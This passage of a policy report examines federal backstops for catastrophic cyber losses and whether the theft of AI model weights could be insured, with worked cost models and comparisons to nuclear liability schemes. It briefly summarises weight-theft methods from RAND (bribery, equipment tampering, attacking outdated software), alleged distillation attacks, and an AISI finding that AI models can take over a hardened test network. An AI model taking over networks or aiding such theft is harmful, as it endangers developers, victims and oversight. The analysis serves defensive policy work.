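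The lack of data is a weak reason to charge insurers nothing for the backstop, because zero is also a guess at the right price and almost certainly too low. Even a rough fee could be higher for an insurer whose customers all rely on one cloud provider. Recouping losses through the same surcharge on every policyholder would not reflect that difference in risk. The Geneva Association favours both premiums for the government's guarantee and a way to recover losses afterwards, according to ProgramBusiness' *Geneva Association Says Public Backstop May Be Necessary for Major Cyber Events*.

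Recoupment also makes voluntary membership harder to sustain, because members want to leave once surcharges begin. A contract can keep them in, but new insurers could stay out and undercut their prices, so FDD suggests making membership compulsory after a payout. If insurers knew this in advance, most would probably join at the start, because they might otherwise have to help repay a loss for which they had received no federal money. Compulsory membership from the beginning would be simpler, though some insurers fear that a backstop would come with a duty to cover every cyber peril.

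A cap sets the most that Congress has promised to pay. Above it, victims bear the loss or Congress improvises. FDD expects an incident of $50 billion or more to need "bespoke government action". But one of its main arguments for a backstop is that emergency aid comes with no clear plan for recovering the money, and that argument applies most strongly to these largest incidents, which its backstop leaves out.

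### A $60 billion loss under three designs

Suppose an attack causes $60 billion of insured losses under US cyber policies in one year. That is about a fifth more than the largest loss the Federal Insurance Office reported from Treasury's simulations.

- **Amended TRIP:** Congress drops certification for cyberattacks (assumed) but keeps the other 2026 rules. The affected insurers had $150 billion of eligible premiums (assumed), and each loses more than its deductible (assumed).
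- **FDD's scheme:** Insurers retain $4.7 billion in total (assumed, to match the trigger) and pay 10 percent above that (assumed, from FDD's example). Loss sharing stops at $50 billion (assumed), and the government later recovers exactly what it paid (assumed).
- **Outage scheme:** The outage lasts 72 hours (assumed). The government pays insurers $400 million for every hour after the first 24 (both assumed), using fees it charges in advance (assumed).

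| | Amended TRIP | FDD's scheme | Outage scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $36 billion | $9.3 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Government pays | $24 billion | $40.7 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Left to victims or emergency aid | None | $10 billion | None |
| Later surcharges | $31.8 billion | $40.7 billion | None |

The insurers pay far less under FDD's scheme because their retention depends only on cyber premiums, while TRIP's deductible is based on premiums from all eligible lines. The TRIP result also depends heavily on which companies insured the victims. If all insurers shared the loss in proportion to their eligible premiums, their deductibles would total $65.4 billion and Treasury would pay nothing.

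The problem with FDD's scheme is instead how long repayment would take after a large catastrophe. The $40.7 billion is more than four years of US cyber premiums. Assuming a surcharge capped at 10 percent of annual premiums, repayment would take about 43 years at today's premiums, or 17 to 18 years if premiums grew by 10 percent a year, even without interest. FDD's claim that recoupment leaves "virtually no cost to the taxpayer" is more believable for a small catastrophe. After a $10 billion loss, the government would pay about $4.7 billion and could recover it in five years with the same surcharge.

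The $50 billion limit could also cut off payments abruptly. If the programme excluded larger incidents entirely, insurers would receive about $40 billion after a $49 billion incident and nothing after a $51 billion one. The outage scheme has a similar problem, because it would pay nothing for an attack that destroyed data but caused only a 20-hour outage, even if insured losses were $60 billion.

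### What have other governments done?

Britain set up Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993 after an IRA bombing campaign, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Pool Re originally excluded damage that terrorists caused by remote digital means, but since April 2018 it has covered physical damage from such attacks and the business interruption that directly follows. Insurance Journal's *Pool Re to Include Physical Damage from Cyber Terrorism, Effective April 2018* (2017) reports that the cover excludes intangible assets, so it presumably does not pay for erased data. The cover would help if terrorists hacked a factory and set it on fire, but it would do little after a worm like NotPetya, which erased data and had no obvious terrorist motive.

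In 2018, Singapore launched what GAO calls the first government-funded cyber risk pool. It was meant to increase the supply of cyber insurance, which is also FDD's main aim. Pool Re instead fills a gap in coverage for attacks by one kind of attacker.

The British government had made no promise to Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) before the 2025 attack. On 28 September, about a month after the attack began, ministers announced a guarantee for a £1.5 billion commercial loan, which JLR would repay over five years. The guarantee was meant to protect JLR's suppliers, who employ about 120,000 people, according to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. Guarantees like this typically cover up to 80 percent of the lender's risk, which would be £1.2 billion here. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production*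 describes the guarantee as the first known case of British financial help to a private company in direct response to a cyberattack.

The chief executive of UK Export Finance, which provided the guarantee, warned that the deal would exceed the agency's exposure limits, according to Global Trade Review's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits*. The next day, in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (2025), the business secretary, Peter Kyle, formally directed him to proceed. Ministers gave Parliament the formal details of the new liability only on 29 October, a month after the announcement, as McDonald (2025) explained in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability*.

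JLR had not borrowed any of the guaranteed money by 30 June 2026, when it had £5.9 billion of cash and available credit (JLR (2026)). The guarantee may still have reassured lenders and suppliers. Because JLR would have to repay whatever it borrowed, the guarantee also left the loss with the company, and so probably discouraged good security less than a grant would have. But ministers announced no security conditions, and a smaller company with fewer suppliers would have little reason to expect the same treatment.

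### How can a promise weaken security?

Moral hazard begins with a simple calculation. Write c for the yearly cost of a security measure, L for the loss from an attack, Δp for the reduction in the yearly chance of an attack, s for the share of the loss that insurance pays, and d for the premium discount that the measure earns. The measure saves the company money if

c < (1 − s) × Δp × L + d

Suppose a $60,000 measure cuts the annual chance of a $10 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. It saves an average of $100,000 a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. If insurance covers 80 percent of the loss and gives no discount for the measure, the company saves only $20,000, which is less than the measure's price. The insurer saves the other $80,000 in expected claims. If it passes all of that on as a discount, the company again saves $100,000.

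A backstop shrinks the discount, because the insurer no longer bears the full cost of a catastrophe. If half of the insurer's $80,000 saving comes from catastrophes and the government pays 90 percent of those claims, the insurer saves only $44,000. The company's own $20,000 saving brings the total to $64,000, just enough to justify the measure. If three-quarters of the insurer's saving comes from catastrophes, the total falls to $46,000, which is too little to justify it.

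FDD replies that the same precautions work against both kinds of attack. Patching, backups and dividing a network into separate parts reduced the damage from NotPetya and also help against everyday ransomware. An insurer that took on careless customers in the hope of a bailout would therefore probably go broke on ordinary claims first.

This addresses basic security well, but not accumulation risk. An insurer could choose only well-protected customers who all use the same cloud provider. Its ordinary claims would be low, and the government would bear most of the loss if that provider failed. FDD's scheme would in effect subsidise the concentration that makes cyber catastrophes possible.

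GAO used earlier financial crises to develop eight principles for federal help to private companies. The government should define the problem, set clear goals, protect its own interests, coordinate with other countries, manage conflicts of interest, communicate openly, ensure accountability and limit moral hazard. GAO considers three especially important for cyber insurance. Congress would need to define which attacks count, protect taxpayers through a fee or recoupment, and keep companies from relying on federal help instead of good security. GAO also wants assistance to be a last resort and its terms to specify when it ends. TRIP, which began as a temporary measure, and FDD's open-ended scheme both fit the second condition poorly.

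### Have insurers improved their customers' security?

Treasury wrote in a 2022 Federal Register notice that insurers can encourage or even require strong security through their prices and conditions. It is less clear whether they do so in practice. FDD wrote in 2025 that underwriting was starting to produce measurable improvements. A year later it told Treasury that cyber insurance was "failing to improve cybersecurity behavior", apparently without any new measurements to explain the change.

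FDD's reasons for doubting insurers' influence on security are plausible. Insurers still rely heavily on what customers report about their own security, and those reports can be wrong or soon out of date. FDD also argues that insurers rarely use the claims process to enforce customers' promises, because they fear losing business or losing in court. But security chiefs say that insurers' questions help them get money from their boards. These accounts show how insurers might influence security, but not how much they have done so. The RIMS survey of corporate risk managers doesn't show this either, because it recorded members' opinions rather than attacks.

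Insurers' results don't settle the question either. After the ransomware wave, insurers asked harder questions and raised prices. Claims, which had exceeded premiums at some insurers, then fell as a share of premiums. But if prices double and claims stay the same, that share halves without any company becoming safer.

Comparing insured and uninsured companies has a similar flaw, because insurers turn away bad risks. One insurer told GAO that it had chosen not to cover the energy sector, partly because it worried about the sector's security. Its customers might suffer fewer attacks than other companies even if the insurer had not improved their defences. A convincing study would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them, but not others, bought insurance or faced new requirements. FDD's data-sharing rule would help researchers because it would pair claims with information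 about victims' security. The rule may be the most useful part of the proposal, and Congress could adopt it without a backstop.

### Which safeguards are likely to work?

**Required controls** are the most direct remedy, and GAO mentions tying federal help to them. FDD objects that fixed rules would stop insurers from learning which measures work. On this view, an insurer that thinks multifactor authentication is overrated should be free to give it less weight, and to lose money if that judgment is wrong. The objection matters for new or disputed measures, but much less for basic ones such as keeping backups. A short list of basics would still leave insurers plenty to experiment with.

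Audits would catch companies that overstate their security, but they cost money and only show a company's security on the day they are done. Continuous checks could be better. FDD mentions an insurer that offers discounts to customers who let it inspect their cloud systems. Compulsory inspections would be hard to justify for a small shop but reasonable for a company with a $100 million coverage limit.

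**Risk-based premiums** reward good security without requiring the government to write security rules. But insurers still measure risk poorly, which limits how well these premiums work, and a backstop weakens them further for the reasons in the example above. A federal fee that rose with how heavily an insurer's customers rely on the same few suppliers would restore part of the incentive. Models disagree about exact losses, but an insurer can usually find out which cloud providers its customers use.

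Requiring **retained losses** takes the least information, because a company that bears 20 percent of its own loss has a reason to be careful even if nobody can measure its security. By 2022 some insurers had begun to make customers pay a share of ransomware claims, according to GAO. Small firms' share can't be too large, because a bankrupt company can't pay it. Insurers can bear more, and FDD's 10 percent seems low next to TRIP's 20 percent.

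The most promising combination is probably a substantial retained share for insurers and large companies, a few basic controls, and a fee for concentration.

### Would a federal promise drive out private money?

Knake supported a federal programme but warned that a bad design could displace private insurers and leave taxpayers to cover the losses. In 2016 federal flood insurance owed the Treasury $23 billion with no realistic way to repay it, and crop insurance cost taxpayers about $8.4 billion a year. Flood insurance is the better warning, because Congress subsidises crop insurance on purpose. R Street (2018), a Washington think tank, asked whether private investors might already have enough capital to cover nearly all cyber risks. Insurers disagree about the need for a backstop, since four substantial events had barely affected the market when Insurance Insider published *The cyber market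 may benefit from a backstop*.

The objection applies strongly to FDD's scheme because reinsurers can't compete with federal cover that costs nothing upfront. They and bond investors might stop offering protection above the $4.7 billion trigger just as they were learning to price it.

Knake replies that a well-calibrated backstop would enlarge the market, because insurers would sell cover that they now consider too dangerous. Pool Re offers some support for this, since it passes part of its risk back to private companies. According to Insurance Journal, Pool Re bought £2.1 billion of cover from 47 reinsurers in 2018, including cover for cyber terrorism. This shows that private companies can still take part in a public scheme, though it doesn't prove that Pool Re made the private market larger.

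The price of the federal cover is the most important part of the design. If the government charged somewhat more than private reinsurers do, insurers would buy private cover first and use the federal programme only for cover they could not buy privately. If no insurer bought the federal cover at that price, Congress would have good evidence that the market did not need it.

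## What would stolen model weights cost, and could any of it be insured?

An ordinary cyber policy would probably cover the investigation of a theft of model weights, but not the value of the weights. It would cover little of the harm to other people if someone misuses the copy, and none of the damage to national security. Coverage for most of these losses depends little on whether the thief works for a government.

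### A copy that nobody can take back

Stealing model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer can keep selling access to its model and may not notice the theft for years. If it does find out, it cannot recall the copy, because the thief may have made others.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explained why the weights matter more than most files. Training a model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the design of the network) and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND cited an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, 750 million words would cost less than $5,000.

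A developer can refuse dangerous requests to its own service and close the accounts of people who make them, but it can do neither when a thief runs the stolen model on other computers.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The simplest are guessing passwords and attacking outdated software. Others include bribing employees, tampering with equipment before it arrives and breaking in with weapons.

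RAND sorted attackers into five groups by capability, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and defined a security level strong enough to stop each group. Experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each group against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest groups but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

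Those scores are from 2024 and may now understate what weaker attackers can do, since AISI has found that AI models can take over a hardened test network cheaply.

There is little public evidence about developers' current defences. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI models. They wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a guess, and such basic precautions would not stop a determined state. They think developers might need the government's help at the top two levels.

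There appears to be no public case of a government stealing a leading developer's weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of a known state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

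In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and using them to train a different model (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Distillation does not copy the weight files, and the result is usually only an approximation of the original. But it affects what a theft would cost, because a rival that can already get most of a model's capabilities by distillation would gain only the rest by stealing the weights.

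### Four losses and who bears them

The loss from a theft has four parts, and they fall on different people.

| Part of the loss | Who bears it | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | The developer | Yes, mostly from invoices |
| Lost competitive value | The developer and its shareholders | Only by estimating what the developer would otherwise have earned |
| Harm to others from misuse | The victims and their insurers, or the developer if victims sue and win | Partly, but it is hard to prove that the attackers used the stolen model |
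| Loss to national security | The public | Not in money |

Investigation and repair are probably the smallest part of the cost, since the theft doesn't interrupt operations. The developer has to find out how the thieves got in, remove them and fix the weakness they used.

Harm from misuse could be by far the largest cost of a theft. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone with a stolen copy could do the same without being monitored. If the result were a worm like the one in Treasury's simulations, thousands of companies would claim on their own cyber policies, and the theft from one firm would become an accumulation problem for the whole insurance market.

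Some victims might sue the developer for poor security. They would have to show that the attackers used the stolen model, that the attack would have failed without it, and that reasonable precautions would have prevented the theft. The first would be hard to prove because malware doesn't usually contain a record of which model helped to write it.

The loss to national security has no obvious price. A foreign military might gain a new ability, or a country might lose part of its lead in AI. The government could say how much it would pay to avoid this, but nobody could check an insurance claim against that figure, and no private company would bear the loss.

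### How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

The cost of training is the simplest measure of what a thief gains. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the sums in the industry have grown enormously. Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (The commitments are for serving customers and building future models too, so they are not the cost of any one model.)

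The money a thief saves by stealing a model instead of training an equivalent one falls quickly over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $25 million to match two years later, even if the price of computing didn't fall.

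Training cost is a poor measure of what the developer loses, though, because the developer still has its model. It loses sales to anyone who uses the copy to compete with it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. If lost sales start at S a month and halve every h months, they add up to

S × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × S × h

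If a rival with stolen weights initially took 5 percent of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would at first lose about $280 million in sales a month. Lost sales would total about $2.4 billion if the monthly loss halved every six months, and $4.8 billion if it halved every 12 months. The 5 percent is arbitrary, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales because Anthropic would no longer pay to serve those customers.

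The true figure could easily be much lower. PitchBook argues that customers have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their systems that they don't switch when a better or cheaper model appears. A foreign intelligence agency is also unlikely to sell subscriptions to a stolen model. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, and a thief could use those in later models, in which case the loss would outlast the stolen model.

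A model's danger probably fades more slowly than its commercial value. Customers compare a model with its newest rivals, so it can become nearly worthless to sell in two years. An attacker only needs a model able to beat the victim's defences, and many companies have old defences.

### What do real cyber policies pay for?

Cyber policies typically pay for forensic investigators, so the developer could probably recover much of the cost of investigating the theft. Cover for repairs is less certain. A guide to one of Beazley's policies describes cover for restoring data, including overtime and outside consultants, but it excludes "the value of lost data that is not restored", new hardware and any upgrade to the company's systems. After a theft of weights, the developer would still have all its data, so it would have nothing to restore. Its biggest bill might well be for better security, which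 this cover would exclude as an upgrade.

Cover for lost income does not help much either, because it usually requires an interruption and the developer's systems never stopped. Policies that cover theft tend to cover theft of money. The crime cover in Hiscox's *CyberClear Admitted Cyber Coverage Part* pays for fraudulent transfers and for money or securities that employees hand over to impostors. Another form, Beazley (2021), excludes the theft of money, securities and tangible property. Weights are none of these, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to them, but a developer would still have to find a part of the policy that covers them.

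Liability cover, which pays when someone else makes a claim against the customer, can include trade secrets. AIG's *Security and Privacy Coverage Section* (2013) includes "any third party's trade secrets" in its definition of confidential information. If thieves copied the weights from a cloud company's data centre, the developer might sue the cloud company, whose insurer might then pay for some of the developer's loss. If they copied the weights from the developer's own servers, the developer could sue only the thieves.

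Some insurers may, however, cover more than the forms above do. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) repeats a list from state insurance regulators of risks that cyber policies may cover, which includes "theft of customer lists or trade secrets". The list does not specify whether insurers would pay for the market value of a secret or only for the cost of responding to its theft. The difference may be small for a customer list, but it could be billions of dollars for model weights.

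Timing is another obstacle. Hiscox's crime cover applies only if the fraud happens, and the customer discovers it, during the policy period. If cover for stolen weights had a similar condition, a developer whose weights were stolen in 2026 but who found out in 2028 could not claim under either year's policy. This would be a common problem, since RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as state agencies, last for years before anyone discovers them.

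An insurer could avoid having to measure the loss by promising a fixed sum on proof of theft. The sum would have to shrink as the model aged, or a developer could profit from the theft of an ageing model. If it started at $1 billion and halved every nine months, it would be about $400 million after one year and $160 million after two. The parties would also need to agree on what proves that someone has taken a copy, which is difficult when the originals are untouched.

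### Do the new AI policies cover model theft?

Insurers have begun to sell policies written specifically for AI. In the broadest survey of these policies, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, ambiguous or not addressed, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

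One of the threats is "model extraction". Six of the 26 products count as covering it: standard cyber insurance, technology liability insurance, and products from Armilla, AIUC, Coalition and Vouch. Two exclude it, one of which is a very broad AI exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley. Providers have taken no public position on whether the other 18 cover it.

That is probably weak evidence that insurance would cover stolen weights. Security researchers generally use "model extraction" to mean reconstructing a model by sending it many queries, which is closer to distillation than to copying a file. The survey has no separate category for the theft of weight files. It also records what insurers say in public materials, not what their contracts would pay, and Leung and colleagues describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound. A policy could count as covering model extraction even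 if it paid only for lawyers and investigators.

Wide coverage of a threat also doesn't show that insurers have experience of it. Leung and colleagues mention a companion study that matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. It found no incidents of model drift, in which a model's performance declines over time, yet seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

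The available cover is also small. AIUC's policy pays up to $50 million and Armilla's up to $25 million, about 2 percent and 1 percent of the lower estimate of lost sales above. Semafor reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure conflict. The broker Aon's head of cyber risk said insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for the companies that build models (Carrier Management, 2025).

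Anthropic gives investors a similar warning. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so this is not a forecast. The warning covers catastrophic incidents in general, but it fits the third part of the loss from a theft, the harm to others, much better than the other three.

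### Does it matter who the thief is?

The most common war exclusions probably would not apply to a peacetime theft of weights, though they might if the weights had major military uses. But TRIP probably would not pay, because a secret theft coerces nobody and does no visible damage.

If both of those are right, whether the developer can insure its own losses depends mainly on the kind of loss and barely on the attacker. If a criminal gang, rather than a foreign intelligence agency, stole the weights, no war exclusion could apply and nobody would need to attribute the attack. The developer could still claim for the cost of investigators but not for its lost lead.

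Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Policy* (2019) defines an "Act of Cyber-Terrorism" broadly enough to include unauthorised entry into a customer's computers on behalf of a government. A silent theft of weights would meet this definition, but not TRIA's. Insurers often use such definitions to limit a war exclusion, so meeting this one may well help the customer, but it would not make the value of the weights an insured loss.

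If a thief threatened to publish the weights, the developer would have a different kind of claim. Many cyber policies cover extortion, so the insurer might pay a ransom. But the developer would have only the thief's promise to delete the weights, and no way to check that every copy was gone.

The attacker's identity matters more for the people whom a stolen model later harms. If a state used the model to attack hospitals during a war, the hospitals' insurers could invoke their war exclusions. Whether those exclusions apply depends on who carried out the later attack, which may not be the thief, since a spy agency could steal a model and lose it to a criminal gang a year later.

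### Would a captive insurer help?

A developer could also insure itself through a captive insurer. Carrier Management reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed this, and the law firm Fenwick suggests captives as one way for companies to fill gaps in their AI cover.

A captive would let the developer write a policy that covered the lost value of its own weights, which would solve the problem of wording but not of money. If the captive paid its parent $2.4 billion that the parent had supplied, the group as a whole would have recovered nothing.

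The captive might make a real difference by passing some of the risk to reinsurers, but they would ask the same questions as any other insurer about how to prove the theft and value the loss. Captives' low deductibles under TRIP would not help if the Secretary could not certify the theft.

The largest developers may not need the help. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to absorb a loss of several billion dollars, though the company has promised far more than that to its computing suppliers. A smaller developer might not survive such a loss, but would also have more trouble funding a captive insurer.

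Captives are also limited as a way to improve security, because a captive that covers only the developer's own losses has no more reason than the developer to prevent harm to the victims of a stolen model. An article from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers can sometimes correct weak incentives to take care. If one insurer covers a whole neighbourhood, it gains when a homeowner makes a house fire-resistant, because that makes the neighbours' houses safer too. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered both a developer and the potential victims of its stolen model would have a strong interest in protecting the weights.

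A pool owned by several developers would be somewhat better placed. Leung and colleagues think captives and mutual pools can work where members' risks are alike, and they note that members would set the standards for preventing losses. Developers would have a financial reason to demand good security from one another. But the few leading developers are fierce rivals, so each might hesitate to show the others where its defences are weak. They may also depend on the same chips and cloud companies, so one flaw could expose several members' weights at once and leave the pool with more claims than it could pay.

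## Should governments share the losses from weight theft or pay to prevent it?

Public money would probably do more good preventing weight theft than repaying a developer afterwards. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, and no payment can retrieve a stolen copy. The case for sharing losses is stronger when the money compensates those other people, or when the developer must accept liability and meet a security standard in return.

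### How much would a developer spend by choice?

Suppose a developer spends $x billion to protect one model, and the chance that a thief copies the weights is 0.4e^(−x). With no spending the chance is 40 percent, and each additional billion cuts it by about 63 percent. A theft costs the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and the developer pays none of that $50 billion.

These figures are illustrative. The $5 billion is slightly above the higher estimate of Anthropic's lost sales. It is also well above the $1 billion to $3 billion that a leading model may cost to train in late 2027, according to projections cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The $50 billion is about the size of the worst worm loss reported from Treasury's simulations. The 40 percent and the effect of each billion are guesses.

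The developer wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, which is

x + 5 × 0.4e^(−x) = x + 2e^(−x)

Another dollar spent on security cuts its expected loss by 2e^(−x) dollars. It stops spending when that reduction falls to one dollar, at x = ln 2, or about $0.7 billion.

A theft costs society as a whole $55 billion, so the total to minimise is x + 22e^(−x). The same step gives x = ln 22, or about $3.1 billion.

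If the state promises to repay 80 percent of the developer's own loss and asks for nothing in return, a theft costs the developer only $1 billion. The first dollar it spends on security then saves it only 40 cents, so it spends nothing. Any promise to repay half or more has the same result.

The state could instead pay a share g of the security bill. Each dollar of security then costs the developer 1 − g dollars, and the developer keeps adding security until 1 − g = 2e^(−x). At the level of security that is best for society, e^(−x) = 1/22, so 1 − g must be 1/11. The state must pay the other 10/11 of the bill (about 91 percent), which is $2.8 billion of the $3.1 billion.

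| Policy | Security spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 billion | 20% | $11.0 billion | $11.7 billion |
| State repays 80% of the developer's loss | Nothing | 40% | $22.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| State pays 91% of security costs | $3.1 billion | 1.8% | $1.0 billion | $4.1 billion |

(The last column leaves out payments between the state and the developer, because they change who pays but not the total.)

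The right subsidy depends only on the share of the loss that falls on others, which here is $50 billion of $55 billion, or 91 percent. If others lost $5 billion, the right subsidy would be 50 percent and the best level of spending would be $1.4 billion. If they lost $500 billion, the subsidy would be 99 percent and the best level of spending $5.3 billion.

The amount worth spending also depends on how much protection the money buys. If the same protection cost ten times as much, the developer would choose to spend nothing. The best level of spending for society would rise to $7.9 billion, and even then the chance of theft would be 18 percent. If protection cost more than 22 times as much, the best policy would be to spend nothing. Nobody has measured how much security spending reduces the risk from attacks by states, and this affects the answer more than anything else in the model.

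The model also assumes that a developer can increase security spending in small increments, but a secure data centre is one large purchase. It leaves out any slowdown in the developer's research.

### Could insurance make developers more careful?

The 80 percent result depends on the state asking nothing of the developer, which no sensible insurer would do. An insurer can inspect a developer's defences, charge more if they are weak and refuse cover if they fall below a standard.

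Such conditions help even in this model. Without cover, the developer's spending and expected loss total $1.7 billion. If the state offered to repay 80 percent of the developer's loss on condition that the developer spent $1.6 billion on security, the developer would be slightly better off accepting. The chance of theft would fall to 8 percent, and the total cost to society would fall from $11.7 billion to about $6 billion. But the state could not demand the full $3.1 billion, because the developer would be better off refusing the cover.

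Liability would give the state much more to bargain with. If the developer had to pay the whole $55 billion, it would spend $3.1 billion without a subsidy. It would also want someone else to cover the largest losses, so the state could offer a backstop in return for the developer accepting liability. Trout (2025) suggests in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that the government charge a premium that reflects each developer's risk. In the model, a premium equal to the expected harm to others would also lead the developer to spend $3.1 billion and would raise about $0.9 billion for the government.

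Trout judges insurance by whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. He finds the best evidence that they do among specialised insurers and mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results. Competing insurers have less reason to do this, because a rival can undercut them once they have made a customer safer.

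He proposes requiring a few major AI developers to carry insurance, against catastrophes only, from one specialised insurer that they would ideally own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive insurer that covers only itself. This seems much better than a broad mandate with low coverage limits, which large developers could satisfy without anyone outside the company examining their security.

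### How the nuclear scheme divides a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for this bargain. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission originally guaranteed damages beyond the private cover. The scheme now has an industry layer between the private and government cover. Above the first $500 million or so, nuclear operators together pay about $13 billion through charges due only after an accident, or about $130 million for each of the roughly 100 commercial reactors. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

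*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear operators' liability as capped at the insurance available to the industry. Victims have to look to the government for losses above that cap, which is about $13.5 billion. The cap makes the risk bearable for operators but weakens their incentive to prevent losses. In the model, a developer that had to pay the first $13.5 billion of other people's losses itself would spend about $2 billion on security, compared with $0.7 billion without liability and the $3.1 billion that is best for society. Sharing most of that sum with rivals, as nuclear operators do, would weaken the incentive further unless the rivals policed one another.

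*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue and given private insurers the confidence to take on more risk. It also argues that a government that promises support in advance can ask for security measures in return, which it can't do if it pays only after a disaster.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on causation, because investigators can easily identify a leaking reactor but may never trace a cyberattack to a stolen model.

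### The CSIS proposal

The most developed recent plan for AI is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It responds to a growing number of insurers excluding AI-related losses from their policies. CSIS fears that companies will not adopt AI if they can't insure it, and that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

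CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents and map the losses that insurers exclude. Otherwise, CSIS says, the backstop would be "authorized in the dark". The backstop would have layers like those in the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS points to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* for their size, which the paper sketches as about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Federal money would be used only after both ran out.

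Governments would also license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers would not have to rely on what customers told them. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the research.) The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own checkers could shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. CSIS answers that the checkers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a checker that depends on repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

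CSIS also says the backstop will cost nothing if the private market copes, because it will never pay out. The state would make no payments in that case, but its promise can still change behaviour before anyone claims. In the spending model, the developer drops its security budget as soon as the state promises to repay its losses. CSIS's private layers would limit this effect, since the industry would bear the first losses.

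The CSIS proposal doesn't discuss the theft of weights. CSIS wants the law to define the trigger as a category of "foundation model failure", meaning the failure of a general-purpose model that many businesses use. A stolen model that writes malware for its thief is working as designed, so Congress would need a different trigger to cover the consequences of theft.

### Fire insurance and spies

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue more broadly that insurers would write standards for AI developers, audit them and pay for safety research, because accurate prices and fewer losses make insurers money. Governments, in their view, would struggle to update their rules as quickly. Insurers have acted on this motive before. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories,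 which tested electrical products, and an institute whose crash tests influenced car design.

Dattani, Kvist and Trout have a stake in this. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which develops standards and insurance for AI, and Trout was a consultant to it. They admit that insurers still lack good models of the risk from the most advanced systems. "Secure" in their article's title refers to AI risks in general, and they don't mention weight theft.

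Fire and nuclear insurance are only partly comparable to insurance against weight theft. Fires don't adapt to brick walls, but a spy agency will study a security standard for gaps. An insurer would also have only a handful of large developers to learn from, and no public case of a state stealing a leading developer's weights. Nuclear insurers inspected plants despite having few accidents to learn from, but they could employ engineers who understood reactors, whereas much of what is known about the best state hackers is classified. Insurers' record in ordinary cybersecurity is also hard to measure.

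Insurers could still enforce the ordinary security measures that stop criminals and less capable states, but they seem much less suited to judging whether a developer could keep out a top intelligence agency.

### The case for prevention

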